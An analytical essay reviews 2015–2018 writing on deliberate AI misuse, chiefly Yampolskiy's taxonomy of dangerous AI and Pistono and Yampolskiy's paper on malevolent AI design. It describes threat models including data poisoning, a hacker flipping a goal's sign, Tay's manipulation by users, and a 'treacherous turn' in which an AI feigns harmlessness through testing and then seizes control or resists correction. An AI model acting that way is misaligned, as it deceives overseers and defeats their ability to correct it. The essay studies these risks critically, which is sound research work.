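# Early catalogues of deliberate AI misuse and malevolent AI design, 2015–2018

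## Accident and deliberate misuse in early thinking about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm by accident, and people can use it to cause harm deliberately. Books and reports on AI risk now usually cover both, but around 2015 most writers on the subject dealt with unintended harm, above all the danger that a capable system would pursue a goal its designers had stated badly. Four texts from 2015 to 2018 dealt with deliberate harm: an open letter against autonomous weapons, a classification of the ways AI can become dangerous, a paper on how someone might build a malevolent AI, and a 26-author report on malicious use.

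### What AI could do around 2015

Most AI systems of the time could do only one task. A program that labelled photographs could not play chess, and nobody could ask a general-purpose chatbot for an essay or working software. Progress within single tasks was fast, though. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported that the best scores on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, rose from about 70% correct to 98% in the roughly five years to 2017. The human benchmark was 95%.

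Games were the other prominent demonstration of progress. Computers had long beaten the best human players at chess. By 2015 researchers had systems that learned to play Atari video games, and Go followed in 2016. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015) pointed to results closer to everyday use, in speech recognition, machine translation and driverless cars.

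Brundage and colleagues gave a rough rule for which tasks AI is likely to master first. A task is promising if someone can simulate it perfectly, if signs of progress come quickly, if there is plenty of data on people doing it well, or if it takes no common sense. Board games meet all four conditions, while tidying a stranger's kitchen meets almost none, and much of robotics had changed far less over the previous decade. For most tasks, machines also needed much more data and time to learn than a person does. Researchers also tend to study tractable problems, so the headline results slightly overstated the field's progress.

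### The badly specified goal

A story about a robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the worry that dominated AI safety. It comes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the document attached to the January letter, repeats it. A designer who wants a clean floor tells a robot to collect as much dirt as possible, because dirt is easy to measure. But the robot can also empty its container, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor, vacuum it up, and repeat.

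No part of this machine is broken, and nobody has tampered with it. Its designer gave it the goal of collecting dirt, which usually leaves the floor clean, and did not think of the situation where it doesn't. Making a clean floor the goal would seem to fix this case. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed out a general difficulty. Although engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets its formal specification, they cannot prove in the same way that the specification is a good one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

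People worried about a mismatch between what owners want and what a machine does when the machine is far more capable than its owners, who might not be able to switch it off as they could a vacuum cleaner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out an early version of this worry in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and argued that the danger lay in premature confidence. People picture any intelligence as more or less human, so they think they can predict it. Researchers might combine algorithms that work without understanding how the whole system works, and still feel sure that the result will be friendly. In this account, people can survive not understanding AI as long as they know they don't understand it. Catastrophe comes from mistakenly believing that the machine is safe, and requires no malice. The chapter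 compares this mistake to that of the first communists, idealists who were wrong about what their revolution would bring.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine much cleverer than people would tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its final goal, since survival and resources help with almost any goal. It would therefore resist anyone who tried to correct it. Bostrom called the vacuum-cleaner problem at this scale "perverse instantiation", in which the system does what people asked, but in a way they did not foresee and would hate. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, repeats its example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles to do it.

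Both of these works concern machines that did not exist. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted problems that researchers could experiment on immediately. Olah (2016), announcing the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that the robot should avoid breaking.

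So perhaps the designer should penalise change in general, in proportion to the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. But the robot would then also resist changes made by other people or by natural causes. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had stood still, though standing still can also be dangerous, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues offered several more ideas of this kind but did not present any of them as a full solution, which suggests how open the problem was in 2016.

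They noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. They described security and military uses of AI as real concerns and said they supported work on both, but set them aside.

### Four terms

An accident is harm from an AI system that its designers and users did not intend. For example, the office robot described earlier might have a good goal this time but, while still learning to mop, try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Accidents can also happen without a breakdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly includes cases where a system carries out its task effectively but still produces the consequences its designers were trying to avoid.

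Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its designers or users meant it to have. The vacuum cleaner that recycles its own dirt is misaligned, even though it does little harm. In the writing of 2015 and 2016, misalignment was one of several causes of accidents, and the accident with the mop had a different cause. Some later authors define the terms differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats misalignment and accidents as separate categories and says a system is misaligned when it knowingly acts against its developers' intent, a definition that would hardly cover the vacuum cleaner.

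Malicious use is the use of AI by a person or organisation to undermine the security of others. Brundage and colleagues included both deploying an AI system and compromising one that belongs to someone else. For example, a fraudster might have a program write a separate, convincing letter to each victim, or a burglar might tamper with a robot vacuum cleaner so that it sends out a plan of the house. "Misuse" has become the common short word for this, but its meaning was looser in 2018, when Brundage and colleagues called algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse.

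Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. The fraudster's program may be fully aligned with the fraudster. Research that makes AI systems follow their users' intentions more faithfully would fix the vacuum cleaner's fault, but it wouldn't stop the fraudster's letters and, if anything, would improve them.

A dual-use technology is one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whatever anyone intends. A drone that can navigate to a house with a parcel is not very different from one that can navigate there with a bomb. Software that searches programs for security holes helps both defenders and attackers. Brundage and colleagues went further and called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. If that is right, researchers cannot avoid harmful applications just by choosing innocent topics, although Brundage and colleagues thought some kinds of research deserve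 special caution.

### The two open letters of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, organised two open letters on AI in 2015, one in January and one in July. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had a large part in both, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed both. People often confuse the two letters, and the Institute's website adds to the confusion by dating the first to October 2015 and the second to February 2016.

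The January letter came out of a conference the Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. Its signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This addresses the problem of badly specified goals but leaves open who "we" are. A few days later Musk gave $10 million for grants for this kind of research, as Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, noted at the time.

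The January documents did address deliberate harm. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that engineers built the system right, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Control is the ability to correct a system once it is running. Security is the prevention of "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", and in discussing it they wrote that attackers would probably use AI in cyberattacks. This discussion takes up a few paragraphs in a document that covers topics from unemployment to mathematical logic.

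They listed questions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Can such weapons comply with humanitarian law? If governments should ban them, can anyone define autonomy precisely enough, and enforce the ban? What would count as "meaningful human control" over a weapon?

Six months later, many of the same people gave an answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), announced on 28 July. It is the earliest of the four texts on deliberate harm. Its signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, arguing that an arms race would otherwise follow. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), a radio report from the same day. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University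 of New South Wales, presented it at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the first signatories.

The January letter calls for research and is addressed mainly to the field itself, with weapons as one open question in an attachment. The July letter is only about weapons and calls for a ban. Someone who doubted that a ban would work, for example, could consistently sign the first letter but not the second.

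### From Yampolskiy's classification to the 2018 report

In November 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had signed the January letter, published a short paper, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). It sorts the ways AI systems become dangerous into eight cells, by cause and by whether the danger enters before or after deployment. The pathways include sabotage, design mistakes and hardware faults from cosmic rays. Yampolskiy argued that most work on AI safety dealt with poor design, but that the most important problem was AI made malevolent on purpose. He thanked Musk and the Institute, who were behind the January letter, for a grant that paid for part of the work, although his emphasis differed from the letter's.

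*Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out general guidelines for building an AI system to do harm. Pistono, an independent researcher, and Yampolskiy knew of hundreds of papers on making a safe machine but none on designing a malevolent one. They followed the example of computer security, where specialists publish attacks so that others can defend against them. They said they had withheld any non-obvious details that would help an attacker and be hard to fix quickly.

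The claim that everyone else had overlooked deliberate harm comes from writers who were not neutral, but Amodei and colleagues support it, because they described their own subject as accidents and left security to others. The claim is still too broad. The January documents included paragraphs on security, and the campaign against autonomous weapons was already under way before either letter. The new step seems to have been treating deliberate harm as a subject of its own and trying to list its forms.

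"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", the last and longest of the four, appeared in February 2018. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge led a group of 26 authors, which included people from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for a New American Security and several universities. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and the group aimed to show how to forecast, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI. They acknowledged that the threat had been discussed before, including at a congressional hearing and a White House workshop, but thought that nobody had yet analysed it comprehensively.

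These 26 people included some who had worked with or alongside the researchers who worried about accidents. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Heather Roff had commented on the January research document. Yampolskiy was also among the 26, so he contributed to three of the four texts. The texts' agreement that malice deserved more attention is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent texts would be.

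Brundage and colleagues also set a narrower scope than Yampolskiy had. They considered only technologies that already existed, at least as laboratory demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years, whereas Yampolskiy's pathways include superintelligence and signals from extraterrestrials. They left out harm that no one intends, such as mass unemployment or the harm that results when rival developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other.

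## Classifying dangerous AI by cause and timing

Yampolskiy wanted to know how AI systems become dangerous. He thought the usual route in films, where the machine becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely. Earlier writers had listed goals that might lead an AI to do harm and kinds of bad behaviour it might show, but as far as he knew, nobody had systematically classified the ways an AI could become dangerous.

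### The eight cells

His classification sorts dangerous AI by whether the danger arises before or after deployment and by which of four causes produces it. Three causes are external to the system: deliberate action, human mistakes, and interference from the environment. The fourth is internal and covers systems that become dangerous by changing themselves. He labelled the resulting eight cells a to h.

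| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | a: sabotage by a programmer | c: a badly chosen goal | e: an AI received in a signal from space | g: a self-improving AI that acquires its own goals |
| After deployment | b: a hacker's change to the goal | d: a misheard command | f: a bit flipped by a cosmic ray | h: an AI that pretends to be harmless, then takes over |

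In cell a, people make the system dangerous before anyone uses it. They may build it for harm, as with military robots or an intelligent computer virus. They may want software that commits crimes while shielding its maker from the law, and Yampolskiy cites a January 2015 news story about a bot that bought drugs and a fake passport. They may also sabotage a system that others meant to be safe. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor might have enough access to do this, and an outsider might modify the source code or supply bad training data.

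Cell b covers systems that were safe on release. The paper's best example is a flipped sign in the fitness function, the formula a system uses to score possible actions. Suppose a medical AI scores each plan as $f = -n$, where $n$ is the number of cancer cases that would result. It picks the plan with the highest score, so it looks for cures. If a hacker deletes the minus sign, the score becomes $f = n$, and the same system, no less competent, looks for ways to cause as much cancer as possible.

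Cell b also covers misuse that leaves the system unaltered, such as lying to an AI or ordering it to do something illegal, which Yampolskiy expected to become much easier once people could buy AI off the shelf and "just add goals". Most of what people now call misuse belongs here, including a fraudster using an ordinary program to write convincing letters. The cell also includes stranger possibilities, such as someone blackmailing an AI by threatening a thing it cares about, or activists freeing one from a laboratory because they think all intelligent beings should be free.

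Cell c covers the problems that most AI safety researchers worked on at the time, such as bugs, badly specified goals and systems that resist correction. It also includes basing an AI on a copy of a human brain without first checking whose brain was copied. Cell d covers mistakes that happen or are discovered while the system is in use. For example, a system may mishear "recognize speech using common sense" as "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense", or a user may clearly ask for something foolish.

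The environmental cells cover the most unusual causes. Cell e is for AI that arrives complete from an unknown source, for example in a message that astronomers pick up while searching for extraterrestrial life. Cell f is for hardware faults. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, and if a single bit marked the system as friendly, flipping it could make the system unfriendly. Yampolskiy called this highly unlikely but thought designers should still allow for it.

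The remaining two cells cover systems that change themselves. In cell g, an AI might start small, repeatedly improve its own design, and along the way acquire its own goals and stop following its built-in rules. Such a system has no clear release date, so Yampolskiy suggested dividing the two cells at human-level intelligence instead of deployment. Cell h covers what a self-improving AI might do once it is more intelligent than people. It might behave well through years of tests and then seize control, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

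This grid gives one cell to an alien signal and another to nearly all the AI safety research of 2015, so it isn't a guide to how likely each danger is. Yet the paper's main conclusion is about priorities, which depend partly on likelihood.

### Why Yampolskiy put deliberate design first

The case for putting deliberate harm first takes up only a few sentences of the paper, and it is easier to judge in steps:

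1. Someone who wants to build a harmful AI can include any fault that might otherwise arise by mistake, from the environment or through the system's own changes.
2. So the worst AI that someone could build on purpose is at least as dangerous as the worst that could arise in any other way.
3. Sceptics who dismiss AI dangers as side effects of particular implementations have no reply to a danger that someone puts in deliberately.
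4. Deliberate malevolent design is therefore the most important problem in AI safety.

Step 2 does follow from step 1. Let $A$ be the set of harmful systems that could arise without anyone intending it, $D$ the set that someone could build on purpose, and $s(x)$ the harm that system $x$ would do. If $D$ contains everything in $A$, then

$$\max_{x \in D} s(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in A} s(x).$$

The tallest person in France is at least as tall as the tallest person in Paris, for the same reason.

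Step 1 has two weaknesses. Accidents can produce faults that nobody has thought of, and builders can't include those on purpose. Builders may also lack the means. If the worst accident would involve the most advanced system in the world, a malicious person with an ordinary computer couldn't build that system from scratch, although they might manage to tamper with the original.

Even if step 1 is true, it only bounds severity, and expected harm is severity multiplied by probability. In an invented example, a given period carries a 10% chance of a serious accident that would do 100 units of harm, and a 1% chance that somebody builds a malevolent AI that would do 300.

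$$\text{Accident: } 0.10 \times 100 = 10 \qquad\qquad \text{Malevolent AI: } 0.01 \times 300 = 3$$

The malevolent AI is three times as bad but accounts for less than a quarter of the total expected harm. It becomes the larger concern only if its probability exceeds about 3.3%. Yampolskiy did not estimate this probability, though he commented loosely on the likelihood of some other routes, such as the cosmic ray and the rebellious robot.

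Comparing severity also stops helping for the worst outcomes. Unless some fates are worse than extinction, an accident that kills everyone is as severe as a malevolent AI that kills everyone, so the greater risk is whichever is more probable.

A year later, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) repeated the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* and added a claim about likelihood. They wrote that purposeful design "is just as likely to include all other types of safety problems" and would probably have direct consequences as well. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.) This claim describes what a malevolent AI would be like if somebody built one. The calculation above is still missing the probability that somebody will.

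Step 3 is more useful than it first appears. Yampolskiy had in mind critics such as Richard Loosemore and Mark Waser, and he was right that "good engineers will avoid that fault" doesn't address people who would build the fault in deliberately. Suppose a reader gives probability $q$ to the sceptics' view that the accident can't happen. With the numbers above, expected harm from accidents falls to $10(1-q)$, which is below the 3 expected from malevolent AI once $q$ is greater than 0.7. A reader who is 80% sure of the sceptics' view therefore has more reason to worry about malevolent AI than about accidents.

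So step 3 can justify the conclusion only for people who mostly agree with the sceptics. Yampolskiy, who called them "AI risk deniers", was not one of those people. Step 3 also doesn't answer other sceptics, who doubt that anyone will build such capable machines at all, because that doubt lowers both probabilities.

I think a better argument lies in his other claim, that malevolent AI is the hardest kind to defend against.

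Unlike a cosmic ray, an attacker looks for another way in after engineers add error-checking. According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's summary, Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper on malevolent AI implied that a safety mechanism does not count as working if it cannot resist malevolent people. That is a good reason to design for attackers even if attacks are rare.

Difficulty is a weaker reason for putting the problem first, however, because if people can do little about it, the same effort might prevent more harm elsewhere. Yampolskiy thought that once AI was widespread, people could do little about cells a and b, at least until creating malevolent AI became a crime. Some writers hoped that an early, benevolent superintelligence would stop anyone from building a malevolent one, but he thought this would very likely fail.

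### Four hard cases

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

If the users caused this, Tay belongs in cell b, where people deliberately feed a released system bad information. But Microsoft had also built a bot that learned from strangers without adequate protection, which is a design mistake and belongs in cell c. Tay arguably fits cell h too, where Yampolskiy had put IBM's Watson because it picked up swearing from bad data. Four months before Tay's release, he wrote what turned out to be a good description of it, that any AI that learned from bad examples could end up "socially inappropriate, like a human raised by wolves".

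Yampolskiy's later treatment of Tay doesn't settle the question. He and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of AI failures that excluded hacking "or other intentional causes" but included Tay. Perhaps they saw the users as part of the normal conditions that a public chatbot has to withstand. A successful attack usually needs both an attacker and a weakness, but each cell in the classification allows only one cause.

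Yampolskiy put military robots and cyber weapons in cell a, as systems that people make dangerous on purpose. But their owners would not call them malevolent, and he acknowledged that distinguishing malevolent AI from "merely an incrementally more effective military weapon system" was an important unsolved problem.

This also affects his argument for priority. The dangers in cell a seem likely because armies pay for drones, and extremely severe because somebody might design an AI to be as unfriendly as possible. These are different systems, so the probability of the ordinary drone cannot be multiplied by the severity of the maximally unfriendly AI.

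An AI can also faithfully serve one community's values and horrify another. In Yampolskiy's example, the Islamic State builds an AI to enforce Sharia law, and people in the West consider it malevolent. An AI that the West built to enforce liberal democracy might look just as malevolent to the Islamic State. Yampolskiy classified both as mistakes, in cell c, which is odd because he specified that the designers built what they intended to build. If the weapon belongs in the "on purpose" column, these systems seem to belong there too, because they also do what their makers want and other people suffer for it.

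Data poisoning, or tampering with training data so that the resulting system misbehaves, is hard to classify mainly because of its timing. Suppose an attacker plants false pages on the web, a developer unknowingly trains a model on them, and the model gives harmful answers a year after its release. The danger entered before deployment, which puts the case in cell a, where Yampolskiy mentioned unsafe datasets. But the harm came after deployment, so someone who classifies cases by when the harm happens would place it differently. The stages are even harder to separate when a system keeps learning from its users after release, as Tay did.

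Yampolskiy conceded that a danger might enter at both stages and that most of the problems fitted several categories, so he put each one where it was most likely to occur. He gave no argument that the eight cells cover everything. "Environment" is a category for miscellaneous cases, which makes it hard to prove that anything is missing, but unemployment caused by AI, which he counted as a mild danger within his taxonomy, has no obvious place. The machines that take people's jobs may work properly, with no design mistake and no one intending harm.

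### How the AI Risk Repository rebuilt the matrix

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere later used the matrix to sort risks from other published classifications, which they combined into one database, the AI Risk Repository. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) counted 1,725 risks from 74 documents in the current version.

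They started with Yampolskiy's scheme because it was simple, comprehensive, well enough defined and often cited by other researchers. He had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

The coders then tried to sort risks with the matrix and revised the categories that didn't work. They first separated intent from cause, which the matrix combines in a single row of headings. They still found "cause" too broad, because a person's intentions and the timing of an event are also part of what causes it. They replaced it with "actor", meaning whoever or whatever makes the decision that leads to harm. They also moved "environment" out of the intent category, because they had used it only for cases without an actor. Finally, they changed "actor" to "entity" after a reviewer pointed out that people use guns to kill people but guns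 are not actors.

The finished scheme has three questions with three possible answers each. Slattery and colleagues were able to apply it to 1,480 of the risks, with these results:

| Question | Shares of the classified risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
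| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" includes risks described too vaguely to classify and risks that fit more than one answer, such as a poisoned model that is dangerous both before and after release. The category is large, but coders don't have to guess. The new definition of intent also makes it easier to classify the AI that enforces one community's values. Its designers expected the outcome, so coders can call the risk intentional without deciding whether the designers were malevolent.

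Under this classification, a risk can be "intentional" without any person intending harm. An AI can also pursue a goal and get the outcome it expects, so a treacherous turn counts as intentional. Among the risks that Slattery and colleagues classified as AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, 51% were both caused by AI and intentional. The equal 35% shares for intentional and unintentional risks are therefore not a comparison of misuse with accidents. The published figures for risks that humans cause intentionally, at any stage, add up to about 23%.

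Most of the risks that humans cause intentionally involve misuse of finished systems. Intentional human action after deployment accounts for 18% of the classified risks, the most common combination of cause, intent and timing. Only 2% involve intentional human action before deployment, the nearest equivalent to Yampolskiy's cell a, which he considered the most important danger.

That doesn't show he was wrong, because these shares only measure what people have written down. A danger listed in many documents is counted many times, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any of the risks were. A single person classified each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way. The shares also change with the choice of documents. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the 2024 version attributed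 51% of the risks to AI and 34% to humans. The gap is much narrower in the current version.

### Reported incidents

Records of actual incidents come closer to providing the missing probabilities. The MIT group has applied the same categories to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview* classifies about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the initiative's *incident timeline*.

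An older set of labels on the AI Incident Database differs greatly from the newer classification, with 72 of 100 incidents labelled as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and the rest as unclear. Different definitions and a different choice of incidents may explain part of the gap. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports of deliberate harm may partly reflect what people find worth reporting. The newer labels also came from a language model, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that it agreed with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

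Even with these reservations, the incidents support Yampolskiy's view that deliberate harm deserves attention, but they offer much less support for his emphasis on malevolent design. Most of the incidents involving malicious actors are fraud, scams and the manipulation of particular people, and the most common purpose of the AI systems across all the incidents is making deepfake videos. Someone who clones a voice to cheat a pensioner can use an ordinary voice generator and does not need to design a malevolent system.

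## What a malevolent AI would be and who might build one

Pistono and Yampolskiy used "malevolent AI" to mean a system that somebody deliberately designs or alters to do harm. They wrote mainly about superintelligent machines, which did not exist, and not about fraudsters with ordinary software.

### Malice, indifference and weapons

An AI could be disastrous for people without being malevolent. Pistono and Yampolskiy used "unfriendly" for a general AI whose effect on humanity is negative, and noted that such a system need not be hostile. Being neutral to people's needs is enough. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) explains that human bodies are a source of the atoms that paperclips require, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that such an AI neither hates nor loves people and simply has another use for their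 atoms. The paperclip machine kills people as a side effect, whereas a malevolent AI might have their deaths as its goal and would then seek out people who were not in its way.

Ordinary malware, such as viruses and spyware, is also harmful on purpose, but a malevolent AI is dangerous for a different reason. Pistono and Yampolskiy borrowed Bostrom's definition of an "artificial intelligence hazard" as one where the threat comes mainly from the sophistication of the program's thinking, not from the equipment it controls at the start. A worm that wipes hard disks is too simple to qualify, but a program that could outwit its owners might qualify even if it could only send text messages.

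A drone with modest software fails the same test, because it is dangerous mainly for its bomb. But a very capable AI that planned an army's campaigns would pass, and its makers would intend it to harm the enemy. A government that kept to the laws of war would call this system a lawful weapon, yet the definition of malevolent AI does not exclude it. Yampolskiy had already called the boundary between the two an important unsolved problem. His paper with Pistono leaves it unsolved and puts the military first among the possible builders.

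### The orthogonality thesis

Pistono and Yampolskiy rejected the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that cruelty is wrong. They appealed to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI can have any goal at any level of intelligence.

The argument starts from Torres's narrow definition of intelligence as the ability to acquire the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. On this definition, a more intelligent agent is better at getting what it wants, but its intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. Torres sees nothing incoherent in a superintelligent machine that believes God wants it to purify the Earth of humanity.

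A machine that is extremely good at planning, persuasion and engineering would be just as dangerous if philosophers defined intelligence to include moral understanding and declined to call the machine intelligent. Anyone using that definition to dismiss the danger would have to show that those skills can't exist without decent goals.

The thesis is only about what is possible, though. It gives no reason to think a malevolent AI is likely, and no method for putting a chosen goal into a machine. A real threat also requires someone who wants to build such a system and is able to.

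### Eleven builders and ten outcomes

Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try. They did not group them, but the motives are roughly these:

| Motive | Possible builders |
|---|---|
| Power | Militaries seeking dominance; governments seeking hegemony or control over people; villains who want to take over the world |
| Profit | Corporations seeking a monopoly by illegal means; malicious hackers who steal or sabotage; criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame; unethical AI safety researchers who want funding and jobs |
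| Destruction | Doomsday cults; depressed people seeking "suicide by AI"; psychopaths who want a place in the history books |
| Recklessness | "AI risk deniers" who ignore caution to show that there is no danger |

The risk deniers don't belong on this list, since any disaster they caused would be an accident. The dishonest safety researchers are also a strange case, because they would presumably want an AI alarming enough to attract grants but not one that ended the world. Most of the others have obvious counterparts in ordinary life. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) repeats the list almost word for word, but Yampolskiy was one of its nine authors, so this is hardly independent support.

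The paper also ranks ten things a malevolent superintelligence might do, from least to most undesirable. The superintelligence could monopolise resources such as money, land and computers, or take political control of governments and companies. It could reveal information hazards, Bostrom's term for risks that arise from spreading true information. It could then impose total surveillance, including of thoughts, or compulsory brain implants that let it override people's minds. The next items are slavery, torture, human extinction and the destruction of the planet or even the universe. The last category covers dangers that only a superintelligence could invent.

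Pistono and Yampolskiy called this order subjective, and it is easy to dispute. They described extinction as arguably the worst option for humans, because nobody can undo it, but ranked two outcomes as worse. They also ranked torture as less bad than extinction, though many people would prefer extinction to the torture they imagined, which the machine would prolong without end in a simulation.

Hardly any of the builders in the table want extinction, except the doomsday cults and perhaps some of the psychopaths. A corporation that wants a monopoly wants the mildest of the ten outcomes, and a repressive government might want surveillance. However, Pistono and Yampolskiy said that a wish to control certain groups, or to gain an advantage over someone, is enough to make malevolent AI attractive. That makes the number of possible builders large, but mostly for the milder outcomes.

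### Who would press the button?

Torres thought that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail but had hardly studied the people who might use them. Writers mentioned "psychopaths" or "terrorists" without saying much more, as do the eleven one-line entries above. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres called the fixation on superintelligent machines a "hardware bias".

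*Agential Risks* proposes studying "agential risk", the risk from agents who might cause a catastrophe. A technology is dangerous only if an agent would use it, by mistake or on purpose, so a peaceful species with many doomsday weapons could be safer than a warlike species with one.

Suppose everyone had a button that would destroy humanity. Anyone who knowingly pressed it would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres argued that this rules out most of the actors usually seen as threats. States want to survive, and political terrorists want to change the world, which they can't do if everyone is dead. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they expect to live on.

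Religious groups come closer. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, hoping to help bring about an apocalyptic war. But its members expected some people to survive, including those under the cult's protection. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed themselves but did not try to kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's.

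Torres worried more about individuals with private grievances, such as school shooters, and thought that the two Columbine killers would probably have pressed the button. This is a guess, since wanting to kill one's classmates does not imply wanting to kill everyone. The number of potentially dangerous people grows if it includes those who would permanently cripple civilisation without ending the species, as the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, might have done. Torres's later chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four aims that are easy to confuse: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war, and causing extinction.

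Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) reached a similar view of motives in *Existential Terrorism*. They thought that among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but that one person can rarely do much towards it. A group can do more, but its members must share an ideology that calls for destruction, and few ideologies do. Unleashing a superintelligence would also take very advanced technical knowledge. They judged terrorists extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale, at least in the near to medium term.

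Much of this reassurance depends on the need for accomplices, which capable AI could reduce. Someone who can't recruit ten skilled people might get the same work from software that follows any instruction. Pistono and Yampolskiy raised a related problem about open-source code, which they generally favoured. If anyone can inspect an AI system, more people can find and repair its faults, but people who could never have built it can also make it harmful.

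### Malevolent people in power

The people with the most means already run states, armies and large companies. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) used "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. It argued that such people often rise to power, partly because they are obsessed with it, and its leading examples were Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who each had a state to build weapons for him.

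Their worst scenario is a dictator of this kind who has an advanced AI that does exactly what its owner wants, and technology that prevents the owner from dying. No rival or successor would ever end the regime. This danger differs from the doomsday button because a sadistic ruler needs living victims. The likely results are therefore in the middle of Pistono and Yampolskiy's ranking, among surveillance, slavery and torture.

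Althaus and Baumann admitted that much of their evidence was fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in others. Political instability and extremist ideology might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later work, gives ideology more weight, counting it as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Many fanatics believe they are saving the world, so they fit poorly into the list of eleven builders.

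*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that some people's values might remain incompatible with a good future even after long reflection. If such people control an AI that follows its owner's intentions perfectly, the success of alignment research makes matters worse.

### Would malice be easier to build?

A malicious builder might not get the AI they wanted, although the argument so far has assumed that they would. They would have the same trouble as researchers who want a helpful AI, who find it hard to specify its goal and to make sure that the system really has it. A dictator, for example, needs an AI that attacks the intended people, keeps doing so as circumstances change, and never turns on the dictator. A half-successful version might be useless or dangerous to its owner. Reversing the usual safety advice may often produce a dangerous system, as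 Pistono and Yampolskiy thought, but a dictator would have little use for one that nobody controls.

The usual reply is that harm is easier to achieve than benefit. To make people's lives go well, an AI has to get many things right at once, including their health, freedom and relationships, because one serious omission can spoil the rest. It can make their lives go badly by ruining just one of these. An AI with a slightly inaccurate copy of human values might therefore lose most of what people care about, while one with a slightly inaccurate copy of a sadist's values could still be horrifying.

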